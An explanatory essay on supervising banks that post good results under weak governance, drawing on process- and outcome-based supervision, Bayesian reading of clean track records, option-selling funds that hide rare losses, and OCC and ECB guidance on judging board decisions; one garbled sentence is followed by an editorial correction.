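# Supervising firms with good results and weak governance: process-based and outcome-based approaches, from banks to AI developers

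## When a firm's results are good and its governance is weak

Prudential supervision is a public authority's continuing oversight of a bank, insurer or other financial firm to keep it safe and solvent. Supervisors read internal reports, question managers, grade the firm and press it to correct what they think is wrong. Few people object to this when the firm is losing money or breaking the law. Regulators disagree about how closely to supervise a firm that earns steady profits, has caused no serious harm and complies with every requirement, but whose board and senior managers make bad decisions about risk. The disagreement is sharpest in the United States, where the federal agencies rewrote parts of their approach in 2025 and 2026.

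### What a supervisor does that a rule-writer does not

Bank economists use "regulation" to mean writing the rules on who may own a bank, what it may do, and how much capital (owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and liquidity (cash, and assets it can quickly turn into cash) it must have. Agencies publish these rules, after taking comments on them. Supervision is separate, as Hirtle and Kovner (2024) explain on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Supervisors check that banks follow the rules, but they also judge a bank's internal processes, controls and governance, and they do much of this in confidence. In *Why Supervise Banks?*, Menand (2021) treats supervision as a form of governance distinct from making rules and from deciding cases.

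Banks are treated this way because their failures can harm people beyond their owners and lenders. An ordinary company that takes a bad gamble mostly hurts its owners and lenders, who therefore have reason to watch it. Insured depositors have much less reason to watch their bank, since a public fund repays them if it fails. They keep supplying money to a bank that takes too much risk, and its owners collect the gains while risking no more than they invested. Economists call the resulting temptation to take too much risk moral hazard. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, also points to losses that spread beyond the bank. A failed bank may bring down its own creditors, depositors may run from banks that resemble it, and hurried sales of its assets push down the value of the same assets elsewhere. If enough banks weaken together, even creditworthy households and businesses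 struggle to borrow. A bank's owners have no reason to consider these wider losses when they weigh risk against return.

The law cannot simply cap a bank's risk of failure because, as Tarullo points out, nobody can observe that risk. A regulator cannot measure whether it is 1% or 5% in the way an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney. Regulators instead set minimum levels of capital and liquidity, which they can observe. But a bank can meet these minimums while its risk of failure grows. The first international capital rules, for example, required no capital against credit lines of up to one year and some capital against longer ones. Banks responded by writing many lines that ran for just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed could, and they reported it.

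Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They grade each bank, generally once a year, from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials spell the rating's name, CAMELS. Each bank also receives an overall, or composite, grade. The management (M) rating covers the board, the managers and how they handle risk. According to Tarullo, a bank with a poor grade pays more for deposit insurance and must seek approval before it changes its directors or senior managers, among other consequences. For the largest groups, the Federal Reserve uses a separate scale, the large financial institution (LFI) rating, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Examiners who find a particular fault can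 also issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that requires the bank to correct the fault but is less severe than a formal order.

### Results, processes and rules

No agency can examine everything, so supervisors must choose where to look hardest. In outcome-based supervision, they choose according to results such as losses, breaches, accidents and financial ratios, while in process-based supervision they choose according to how a firm makes decisions and controls risk, whatever its results so far. Most agencies mix the two. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, calls the standard international approach "risk-based supervision" in its *Nature of prudential supervision* (2026). Under this approach, supervisors assess each line of a bank's business together with the quality of its management and controls, and concentrate on the areas of greatest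 concern. This gives more weight to process, though a bank with mounting losses would also get more scrutiny.

Process-based and outcome-based approaches both differ from prescriptive rules, which specify in advance what every firm must do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, by specifying the equipment or steps it must use. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output, by setting a level of pollution or injury that the firm must not exceed and leaving the method to the firm. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write its own controls.

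Food safety shows how the last of these works. Inspectors in American meat plants used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the points at which it could control them. The plant then had to set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and say what it would do when one was exceeded.

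Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right stage to regulate depends on how hard it is for the government to measure the output and how alike the firms are. If the output is easy to measure, performance standards work well. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe the technology. When the output is hard to measure and the firms differ, neither approach works well, and the case for regulating management is strongest. Banks seem to fit this last case. Nobody can observe their risk of failure, their business models vary, and because their raw material is money, they can move into a new line of lending much faster than a manufacturer can retool.

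Some simple algebra in the same article shows a catch. Let *C* be a firm's cost of making a plan and *M* its gain or loss from carrying the plan out. The firm learns *M* only after planning; before that it has an expectation, E(*M*).

- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any prompting.
- If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, the regulator need only compel the planning. Massachusetts took this view when it made factories write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not oblige them to follow the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects.
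- If *M* is negative, the firm has no reason of its own to follow its plan, and the regulator has to enforce the follow-through as well. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that the commonest case is the one in which the firm wants neither to plan nor to follow through.

A bank can write an excellent policy on internal risk limits and still have a short-term incentive to exceed them when they stand in the way of profitable business. A supervisor who checks only that the policy exists will learn little about whether anyone at the bank intends to follow it.

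### Bank A, and three different faults

Bank A, an invented example, has made a profit in each of the last eight years and has never breached a capital or liquidity rule. Its directors approve what managers bring them and seldom challenge it. The bank has limits on the risks it takes, but it raises each limit whenever its business reaches it.

People who argue about banks like Bank A tend to confuse three faults that can occur separately. The first is breaking a rule, which is a matter of fact and law. A well-run bank may do this through a clerical error, and Bank A has broken none of the rules that protect solvency. The second is weak paperwork, such as missing minutes, an out-of-date policy, or a committee that met without a quorum. The third is weak governance judgement, meaning that the board and senior managers make poor decisions about risk, however well or badly those decisions are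 documented.

Much of the current debate in the United States is about the second fault. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained in a 2026 speech that too many MRAs are issued for gaps in policy documents, attendance at committees or immaterial breaches of internal limits, according to a report by Starling Insights. If she is right, examiners have been spending effort on things that matter little. But her complaint does not apply to Bank A, which never breaches a limit because it moves the limit whenever the business reaches it. An examiner who counted breaches could easily grade Bank A above a more careful bank that holds its limits firm and records an occasional breach.

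The reverse mistake is also possible, because raising a limit can be sensible. A growing bank may need larger limits, and eight years of increases might reflect eight good decisions. The pattern is worrying because the limit is raised every time and the board does not ask why. That is a reason to suspect poor judgement, but it falls some way short of proof.

### The case for acting early

The fullest recent argument for intervening at a bank like this is *Act early or pay later* (2025), a paper by Balan, Restoy and Zamil for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. On their view, governance is an earlier indicator than profit, because decisions by a board and its managers determine what a bank will be exposed to later, and the figures reflect those decisions only after a delay. Favourable markets can lengthen that delay considerably, so even a poorly managed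 bank can report superior results and meet or exceed its capital and liquidity requirements. By the time the ratios fall, the weakness has had years to grow.

The argument depends on how long bad loans can take to show up, which Tarullo also stresses. A badly judged loan may pay interest on time for years, until a recession or a slump in one sector, whereas most industries discover a bad product soon after it leaves the factory. In benign conditions, when the events that would expose a firm's weaknesses have not occurred, careless and careful lending can produce much the same accounts. Tarullo notes that the three sizeable American banks that failed in spring 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, appear to have complied with the applicable requirements for most of the period that official reviews later covered, with one possible exception.

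Balan and her co-authors studied supervisory practice in eight jurisdictions, interviewed senior supervisors and read the official inquiries into the 2023 bank failures. Their evidence establishes that a bank can have good results despite weak governance. It can't establish how often weak governance ends in failure, because the inquiries cover only banks that failed and leave out those that have survived for decades with passive boards.

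Another reason to favour early action is that supervisors' own incentives tend to make them wait too long. According to the Basel Committee's *Frameworks for early supervisory intervention* (2018), a supervisor who wants to act when a bank has broken no rule bears the burden of proof. The supervisor immediately faces resistance from the bank, and perhaps political pressure, while the harm from doing nothing looks small in the short term. The same document lists weak risk culture and governance among the faults that warrant early intervention, along with the use of force of personality or position to override a bank's own limits. The Committee's 2026 guidelines go further and include the possibility of corrective measures against a weak bank even when its capital, liquidity and earnings appear strong.

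A supervisor can act early without acting harshly. Balan and colleagues use the term "qualitative measures" for requirements aimed at a bank's governance, risk management or business model rather than its amount of capital or liquidity. These range in severity from asking for more frequent reports to restricting the bank's business or removing its managers. Someone who thinks it absurd to dismiss Bank A's managers on the present facts might still think it reasonable to ask them to explain the last few increases in their limits.

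### The case for leaving the firm alone

Opponents argue that firms understand their own risks better than the government does, which is partly why Coglianese and Lazer themselves favour management-based rules. If so, an examiner who tells the board of a successful bank that it decides badly is overruling people with more knowledge, more at stake and eight years of profits to point to. In *What good supervision looks like*, Elderson (2025), vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, argues strongly for examining governance but still says that supervisors must not substitute their judgement for that of a bank's senior managers. That rule is hard to follow in practice. Asking a board to show why it raised a limit respects its right to decide, but if the examiner keeps rejecting the answers until the board lowers the limit, the examiner has in effect made the decision.

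Another objection is that supervision is costly. A bank spends money and managers' time satisfying examiners, and may turn down loans it ought to make. The research that Hirtle and Kovner review only partly supports this objection. Nearly all the studies find that banks under more intensive supervision take less risk, and most find a neutral or positive effect on profitability. The results on lending are mixed, with some studies finding that credit shrinks. Hirtle and Kovner warn that these estimates hold for the levels of supervision that prevailed at the time, and that a dramatic increase might be more costly. The findings also concern supervision as a whole and do not isolate the effect of examiners pressing a profitable bank about its governance.

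Accountability seems to me-free observers the weaker flank of supervision, and Tarullo, who thinks the function indispensable, is severe about it.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. Please delete it; the paragraph should begin as follows.]

Supervision is weaker on accountability, and Tarullo criticises it severely on this point, though he thinks supervision is important. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should try to make banks. Because the work is confidential, the public usually learns what supervisors did only after a bank fails, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an intervention averted a disaster or only inconvenienced a sound bank. Agency leaders also find line examiners hard to monitor. They respond by systematising the work, which can discourage the judgement that justifies having supervisors and burden banks with unnecessary demands. Tarullo would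 therefore confine supervisors to protecting the level of safety that the rules already aim at. He would not have them quietly raise that level or dictate the design of a bank's governance.

In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2025) published in June, Bowman argued that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, which threaten a bank's safety and soundness, and not be distracted by lesser procedural and documentation shortcomings. Her position is narrower than her critics sometimes suggest. In the same speech, American Banker reported, she called examiner judgement legitimate and necessary, provided that it rests on the materiality of what examiners find. According to Banking Dive, she also said that the goal should be banks that can fail without destabilising the rest of the system, not the prevention of every failure. The Basel Committee likewise accepts that supervision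 can never reduce the probability of failure to zero. The argument for watching Bank A's board closely depends mostly on how far depositors, the insurance fund or other banks would share the loss with its owners if it failed.

In a speech covered by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Bowman had earlier pointed to an "odd mismatch" between large banks' sound finances and their supervisory ratings. She took it as a reason to ask whether subjective judgement was distorting the ratings. It may have been, but the same mismatch would appear if examiners had correctly spotted weak governance before any shock arrived. We cannot tell from the mismatch alone which is happening. The answer depends on how much we can learn about the people in charge from a run of good years.

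## How much a record of good results proves

Estimating the failure rate of a bank that has never failed is what statisticians call a zero-numerator problem. The obvious estimate, failures divided by years, is zero, but Bank A could still fail. Its record does rule out some very high failure rates, which a short calculation can identify.

### What eight clean years rule out

Suppose that a bank has the same probability *p* of failing in every year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were very high, a long clean run would be surprising. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the run less than 5% probable. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

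*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight years the bound is about 31%, so by this standard Bank A's record is compatible with a chance of failure of nearly one in three every year. That is an upper limit, and hardly any real bank is so dangerous, but a supervisor who wants to assume a much lower figure needs grounds beyond the eight-year record.

Surgeons use a shortcut for the same calculation, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise doctors who have not seen a particular disaster in *n* operations to take 3/*n* as the maximum risk. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when the risk *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. With few operations, the bound on *p* is too large for the second approximation to hold, so Eypasch and his colleagues restrict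 the rule to more than 30 cases.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

In a few years, a busy surgeon can perform the 300 operations needed to bring the bound down to 1%, but a bank that counts each year as one trial would need three centuries. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated how much data an analyst would need to estimate the probability of a rare event. If the event's true annual probability *p* is 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points either way with 95% confidence requires *p*(1 − *p*)/0.01² = 475 years of data.

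The upper bound is also a poor tool for comparing firms. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities, and because comparisons that use it can be incoherent. A supervisor who ranked banks this way would give a three-year-old bank a maximum risk of 63% and a thirty-year-old bank one of 9.5%, only because of their ages. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using Bayes' rule to be "candid" rather than "conservative", which means starting from everything already known about the risk and considering the whole range of uncertainty, not just its upper end.

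### Bank A by Bayes' rule

The supervisor wants to know whether Bank A's governance is weak or strong. Invented but plausible numbers show how much the bank's record helps answer this. Suppose that one year in ten brings stress, such as a recession or a sudden loss of funding, and that banks fail only in stress years. A weakly governed bank fails in half of those stress years, and a strongly governed bank fails in one in twenty of them.

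- If Bank A is weak, its chance of failing in any year is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and its chance of surviving eight years is 0.95^8 = 0.663.
- If Bank A is strong, its chance of failing in any year is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and its chance of surviving eight years is 0.995^8 = 0.961.

Eight years without a failure are about 1.45 times as probable if the bank is strong as if it is weak (a likelihood ratio of 0.961/0.663). A supervisor who initially thought strength and weakness equally likely should now put the probability of weakness at 0.663/(0.663 + 0.961), or about 41%, down from 50%.

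The drop is small because most weak banks also survive eight years. On these assumptions, there is a 43% chance that the period contained no stress year, and about 65% of the weak banks that survive it never faced one. So the result depends heavily on what the supervisor knows about those years.

| What the supervisor knows about the eight years | Probability that Bank A is weak |
|---|---|
| Only that stress comes one year in ten on average | 41% |
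| All eight were benign | 50% |
| One was a stress year | 34% |
| Two were stress years | 22% |
| Three were stress years | 13% |

If all eight years were benign, weak and strong banks were both certain to survive, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the record should not change the supervisor's view of the bank. Surviving one known year of stress is stronger evidence than surviving eight years about which the supervisor knows nothing. A bank that wants credit for its history should be able to say which bad periods it came through and how much it lost in them.

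These figures depend on assumptions that a sceptic may want to change. If weak banks failed in every stress year instead of half of them, the record would be much stronger evidence, but the probability that Bank A is weak would still be 31%. The supervisor's initial estimate matters more. Under the original assumption, a supervisor who began at 20% ends at 15%, and one who began at 80% ends at 73%. People who disagreed about Bank A before they saw its record will mostly still disagree afterwards.

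Bank A has survived and also made a profit every year. The profits would count in its favour if well-governed banks earned more than badly governed ones in benign conditions. But a careless bank can lend to borrowers whom others turn away, charge them more and report higher profits until a recession comes. In that case, high profits in good years would be evidence of weak governance. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), shows that a similar problem can arise outside banking. In his model, an employee who works harder always improves the odds of a good result, but a higher result can still be evidence of less effort. This is because the evidence depends on how probable that exact result is with more effort compared with less, and this ratio need not rise steadily as results improve.

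### Steady gains and rare losses

Lo gave an example of a record that looks superb for this kind of reason. He invented a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund) called Capital Decimation Partners and used actual market prices to calculate what it would have earned from January 1992 to December 1999. Its total return was 2,721%, against 367% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset divided by the variability of returns, was about twice the index's. Like Bank A, it made a profit in each of eight years.

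The fund needed no skill to do this. Every month it sold put options on the index, which are contracts that oblige the seller to pay if the index falls below a stated level. The levels it chose were about 7% below the current price, and the contracts expired within three months. In effect, it sold insurance against a market crash and kept the premiums. When Russia defaulted on its debt in the summer of 1998, the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, nearly a third of its value. It then gained 27% in October and finished the year up 87%. An investor who saw only the annual results would have thought 1998 was one of its best years.

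Anyone who saw the fund's holdings would have spotted the trick, and bank examiners, unlike most investors, can inspect holdings. Lo therefore described a second fund, which held only shares and cash. It bought more of a share when the price fell and sold when the price rose, in quantities that reproduced the gains and losses from selling a put option. In one week, as a share fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. To a casual reader, this looks like bargain hunting. With 500 such securities in the portfolio, an investor could see every position and still miss the risk. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found a related problem in the reports that hedge funds file with regulators. When a portfolio includes options, the reporting rules allow a wide range of actual risks, especially if the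 fund does not report a standard measure of possible losses.

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked out how long a manager with no skill could keep up this kind of performance.

1. The manager wants to multiply the return on some ordinary investment by a factor *x*. To beat it by 10%, *x* is 1.1.
2. He sells options that would wipe out the fund if he had to pay on them, and invests the premiums. He picks the options so that the premiums raise the fund's value by exactly *x*.
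3. The market price of such options limits the danger. The chance that he has to pay is at most 1 − 1/*x*, which here is about 9%.
4. He therefore survives each year with a probability of at least 1/*x*, and survives *T* years with a probability of at least 1/*x*^*T*.

At 10% a year, the manager has at least a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years. The same formula gives 47% for eight years, the length of Bank A's record. Foster and Young add that he may be a fraud or may sincerely think he has outsmarted the market, and that his investors are in the same position either way. A bank's directors could also sincerely believe that their profits reflect skill.

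Foster and Young tested four changes to how investors pay managers that might expose such managers, and all four failed. Delaying the bonus for ten years does little, because the false gains keep compounding and offset the growing chance of ruin. In their example of a $100 million fund, the unskilled manager collects a final bonus of $43.3 million if the fund lasts the ten years. The chance of that is 38.6%, so the bonus is worth about $16.7 million to him on average. Paying a bonus only when the fund reaches a new high does not help, since the fund reaches one every year until it collapses. Making the manager invest his own money does not separate the skilled from the unskilled either.

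Any fine heavy enough to drive out unskilled managers also drives out skilled ones. Let *P* be the total factor by which the record beats the ordinary investment, *F* the manager's fee, and *D* a deposit that he forfeits if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could invest *D* himself and gain *D*(*P* − 1), so he will accept the contract only if *F* is larger than that. An unskilled manager collects *F* with probability 1/*P* and loses *D* with probability 1 − 1/*P*, so he will accept only if *F*/*P* is larger than *D*(1 − 1/*P*). Multiplying both sides by *P* gives *F* > *D*(*P* − 1), which is the same as the skilled manager's condition.

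The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), offers a little more hope for measurement than for pay, noting that some performance measures resist manipulation. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, in the *Journal of Finance*, looks for contracts that would give managers no reason to hide rare losses. Better contracts might improve future conduct, but a supervisor cannot use them to work out what produced an existing record. Foster and Young advise skilled managers to disclose more about their strategies and the risks their investors bear.

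A bank that makes loans likely to default only in a recession resembles the fund that sells crash insurance. The extra interest is its premium, which it collects every year until a recession arrives. But a bank's loans usually go bad at different times, its owners can lose a great deal without losing everything, and examiners can read the loan files. The 47% still refutes the idea that eight years of steady profit would be almost impossible without good judgement, but these differences mean it is not an estimate of how many successful banks are merely lucky.

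### When further evidence is worth collecting

If a record leaves so much open, it seems sensible to look for other evidence. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave an exact condition for when doing so is worthwhile. An owner employs a manager and cannot observe the manager's conduct, *a*. The owner sees only an outcome, *x*, which depends partly on conduct and partly on luck. Should the manager's pay also depend on some further signal, *y*? Holmström proved that *y* has value unless the joint probability of the outcome and the signal can be split into two parts:

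*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*)

The signal appears only in the first part, and conduct only in the second. If the equation holds, the signal adds no information about conduct once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the signal is worth using. This is the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists regard it as perhaps the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard, although the exact condition changes when one of Holmström's mathematical assumptions fails.

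In home insurance, the size of a loss can be a signal with no value. If good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes, an insurer who already knows that a burglary happened learns nothing more about the locks from the size of the loss. Holmström's other example is a repairman who looks after a machine but cannot control one of its parts. If the machine breaks down, it helps to know which part failed, even though that fact concerns his luck more than his effort. In the same way, a supervisor learns something about Bank A by finding out how similar banks did. If nearly all of them made money for eight years, Bank A's profits mostly reflect good conditions for banks.

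The principle supports examining governance as well as results. Eight benign years contain almost no information about how the directors weigh risk, so a reliable account of why they raised the limits would add to what the supervisor knows. Holmström shows that even a very noisy signal has some positive value if it costs nothing to collect and use. But examiners are expensive, and the theorem does not give the size of the benefit. It also concerns the design of pay contracts, whereas a signal has practical value to a supervisor only if it might change what the supervisor does next.

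Holmström also described a cheaper arrangement, in which the owner investigates only when the outcome is bad enough. This closely resembles outcome-based supervision and is often the right choice. A restaurant chain can wait for complaints before inspecting a branch, because the first complaints usually arrive while the damage is small. The arrangement is much less attractive when the first bad outcome may be the collapse of the firm, because the owner can then only learn why it failed. Holmström also mentions random checks, which save money and don't require waiting for a disaster.

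### Hard figures and soft grades

Defenders of outcome-based supervision reply that a bank's profits and losses are facts that auditors have checked, whereas a governance grade is one examiner's opinion. They are right that the figures are harder to dispute. Two accountants will probably agree more closely about last year's profit than two examiners will about a board, and a bank can contest an arithmetical error more easily than an examiner's impression.

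But a figure can be accurate and still have little bearing on the question. Likelihood ratios are the useful comparison. A mediocre examiner might give a poor grade to 60% of weakly governed banks and, wrongly, to 40% of strongly governed ones. A poor grade from this examiner is 1.5 times as probable if the bank is weak. Bank A's eight clean years were 1.45 times as probable if the bank was strong. If this examiner gives Bank A a poor grade, the probability that it is weak returns to about 51%, so an opinion only somewhat better than a coin toss is enough to cancel the whole record.

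If the examiner had given poor grades to half the banks of each kind, the ratio would be 1 and the grades would be worthless. Finding out which of these cases is closer to the truth requires comparing past grades with what later happened to the banks; calling the grades opinions doesn't answer the question. The calculation also assumes that the examiner's errors are unrelated to the bank's results. If the examiner gives the board a better grade because profits are good, the calculation just counts the profits twice.

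There is experimental evidence that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles for money that other people had made under uncertainty, and how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no further reason to think the choice wise or foolish. They still rated the thinking as better, rated the decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them when the outcome was good.

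The first of these experiments was small, with 20 participants who each judged 15 medical cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people recruited online, using a changed design and a plan registered in advance. It again found that outcomes affected the ratings. Lewis and Simmons (2020) call the tendency pervasive and cite research that found it in ethical judgements too. None of these participants was a bank examiner, and experience may reduce the effect, though it probably does not remove it.

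A supervisor can still learn from results because, unlike the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, a supervisor never knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Directors may have had good reasons that the examiners did not see, and a good outcome is some evidence that they did have them. The mistake is to give results more weight than their likelihood ratio supports. It can also work against managers, because an investigator who knows that a bank collapsed will tend to judge its past decisions harshly, including ones that were sensible at the time. The official inquiries into the failures of 2023, on which Balan and her co-authors relied, may have been biased in this way.

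### When a record proves a good deal

In other settings a clean record is very good evidence, and Bank A's case is no reason to distrust a surgeon with 3,000 successful operations. The difference lies partly in the number of independent trials. If a bank has 100,000 small consumer loans, the bank and its supervisor can learn something from each loan about how well the bank chooses borrowers. But the bank makes only a few decisions on which its survival depends, so its record is weaker evidence of how well it makes those.

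Trials are hard to count, however, because things that seem independent in normal times may fail together. Lo gives the example of two funds whose returns share only a rare shock, with a probability of one in a thousand. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations, the correlation between the funds is below 1% over a long period but about 90% when the shock occurs. Similarly, a hundred thousand loans made to households in one region during one property boom may amount to far fewer than a hundred thousand independent trials.

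The variety of conditions in a record therefore matters as much as its length. A lender that has come through a recession, a sharp rise in interest rates and a run on similar banks has done well in the conditions that separate careful lenders from careless ones. On the assumptions used earlier, good results in three stress years reduced the probability of weakness from 50% to 13%, whereas good results in any number of benign years would have left it at 50%.

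A record is also more informative when failures are usually small and frequent. If poor lending shows up first as a few late payments, a bank with hardly any late payments has probably been lending well, and a supervisor can wait for the numbers to worsen before acting. Breaches of internal limits could also warn of problems before they cause serious losses, but Bank A has lost those warnings by routinely raising its limits.

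Finally, past results are good evidence only if the firm has stayed much the same. New managers, a new product or rapid growth can make the early years nearly irrelevant. Bank A's higher limits let it take risks today that it could not have taken eight years ago. If the last big increase in those limits came two years ago, only two years of the record apply to the bank as it is now, and the 95% upper bound on its yearly chance of failure rises from 31% to 78%.

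## How to assess a firm's judgement without waiting for losses

Bank A's directors have made many decisions about risk in eight years, leaving drafts, emails, model results and minutes. An examiner can read these without waiting for a recession and assess whether each decision was sensible given what the directors knew at the time. The work has five steps.

1. The examiner chooses the decisions, perhaps half a dozen that changed how much the bank could lose, such as a higher limit, a new product or an acquisition. A bank left to choose would offer its best ones. The examiner should draw some at random and include some proposals that the board refused. A board that has never refused anything may not be looking hard at what it approves.
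2. The examiner reconstructs what people at the bank knew on the day. The sources are dated papers, including earlier drafts of the proposal and any model results that did not reach the board.
3. The examiner finds out who objected and what happened next. Sometimes the proposal changed or someone answered the objection, and sometimes it vanished between one draft and the next.
4. The examiner compares the decision with what similar banks did when they faced the same choice.
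5. The examiner asks directors and managers what they would do if conditions turned against them, and checks whether the bank could actually do it.

The reconstruction is hard to do fairly because examiners usually know how the decision turned out. Like Baron and Hershey's students, they may be too generous to a choice that has gone well so far, such as a loan that has paid interest for two years. A supervisor could have one examiner gather the papers dated up to the day of the decision, and have a colleague who does not know what followed assess them. This will not work for a decision that everyone in the agency remembers, but most decisions about limits are obscure enough.

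Supervisors are better placed than any single bank to compare banks, because they see where risks build up and which weaknesses recur across many of them (Elderson 2026, *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*). But similar banks can make the same mistake. According to the OCC's examiner handbook, *Problem Bank Supervision* (2021), the 2008 crisis showed that boards had often failed to set reasonable limits on particular kinds of lending, most notably on commercial property and construction. An examiner who compared one of these banks with its neighbours might have found nothing unusual.

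Questions about stress matter most for a bank like Bank A, which may not have faced any. The OCC tells examiners to review senior managers' experience of adverse conditions and to discuss what they would do if their plans failed. The Toronto Centre's *Supervising Corporate Governance* (2022), a note from a body that trains financial supervisors, recommends open-ended questions. A manager who has never thought about a fall in property prices can still say yes when asked whether the bank has a plan for one, but will find it harder to answer "Which loans would you stop making first, and who would decide?" It helps to ask several people separately. If the chief executive expects to sell loans in a slump and the treasurer expects to find no buyers, the bank does not have a plan. Managers can rehearse their answers, so an examiner should also look at what they did in the last small setback.

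### Where the evidence is

The OCC's handbook has a long list of warning signs. In August 2026 the OCC still described the handbook as the central reference for its policy on problem banks, which it defines as banks with an overall CAMELS rating of 3 or worse. Many of the signs can appear well before a bank's rating falls that low. The OCC believes that poor decisions and excessive risk-taking generally happen in good economic times, and it forbids examiners to dismiss faults just because a bank is well rated or financially strong. It cites a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation study that found that 36% of the banks that failed between 1980 and 1994 had held one of the two best overall ratings within two years of failing.

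Board minutes are the obvious place to start. The OCC wants examiners to check whether the minutes show directors challenging senior managers, and whether the reports that directors received were accurate, complete and on time. It also treats discontinuing an important report as a possible sign of misconduct. Minutes are weak evidence on their own because someone writes them afterwards and the board approves the wording, so drafts and emails from before the meeting are better evidence.

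The items about limits on the OCC's list include rising non-compliance with a bank's own policies and growth far above its budget or strategic plan. Bank A has no breaches to count, so its examiner should list every request for a higher limit, with the reason given and who approved it, and count the refusals.

Changes to a bank's risk models can also help an examiner assess its judgement. The OCC warns about models that are too simple for a bank's size or risks. An examiner can also compare the date of each change with the result that came just before it. Honest corrections should sometimes raise the measured risk and sometimes lower it. If the two were equally likely, the probability of eight changes in a row lowering it would be 1 in 256. Reductions may be more likely at a bank that is becoming safer, but someone there should be able to explain the run.

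How managers treat internal audit shows what they do with bad news. The OCC's warning signs include restrictions on what auditors may examine, unusual reporting lines, frequent changes of auditor and high turnover among audit staff. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) also warns of managers who filter reports from risk or audit staff before the board sees them.

The same draft warns about bonus rules that exist only as a formality, such as when a bank has the right to reclaim bonuses but never uses it. The ECB commends cutting the bonus of an employee whose actions breach a risk limit, which Bank A would not do.

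How quickly a bank fixes known faults is probably the easiest evidence to obtain, since the supervisor already has the dates. The OCC asks examiners to concentrate on overdue corrections and on faults that recurred after the bank had supposedly fixed them. A recurring fault suggests that the bank did not fix the underlying cause.

None of these signs is conclusive. Auditors sometimes resign for ordinary reasons, and a forceful chief executive may also be a good one. The OCC expects examiners to discuss each sign with the bank's managers before deciding whether there is a problem, and the ECB wants its red flags assessed together and case by case. Even good figures can be a warning sign. The OCC's indicators of loan fraud include a rate of late payment that is unusually low for the kind of loans the bank makes and the state of the economy.

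### Europe's missing guide and the Dutch experiment

The ECB will not finalise its draft guide. The draft drew more than 1,000 comments in consultation, and the ECB (2026) announced in June that it would replace it with a report devoted only to good practices, planned for the first quarter of 2027. Until then, a 2016 ECB statement on governance stays in place, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026). The change matters because a guide sets out what supervisors expect, whereas a report of good practices describes arrangements that have worked at some banks and that others are free to ignore.

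Elderson denies that this weakens the ECB's commitment. He still says bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable warning sign that a bank is heading for trouble. But he accepts that a departure from a guide should not by itself trigger a supervisory reaction. The supervisor has to identify the underlying risk and explain how the finding relates to the law and to that bank's circumstances. This is a sensible requirement when assessing judgement, because a bank can make good decisions in ways that no guide describes.

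The draft is still useful as a description of what to look for. It lists red flags in two columns, one for formal arrangements, such as deficiencies in the whistleblower procedure, and one for behaviour, such as a fear of reporting mistakes. Staff at a bank can be too afraid to use the procedure even when it has no flaws.

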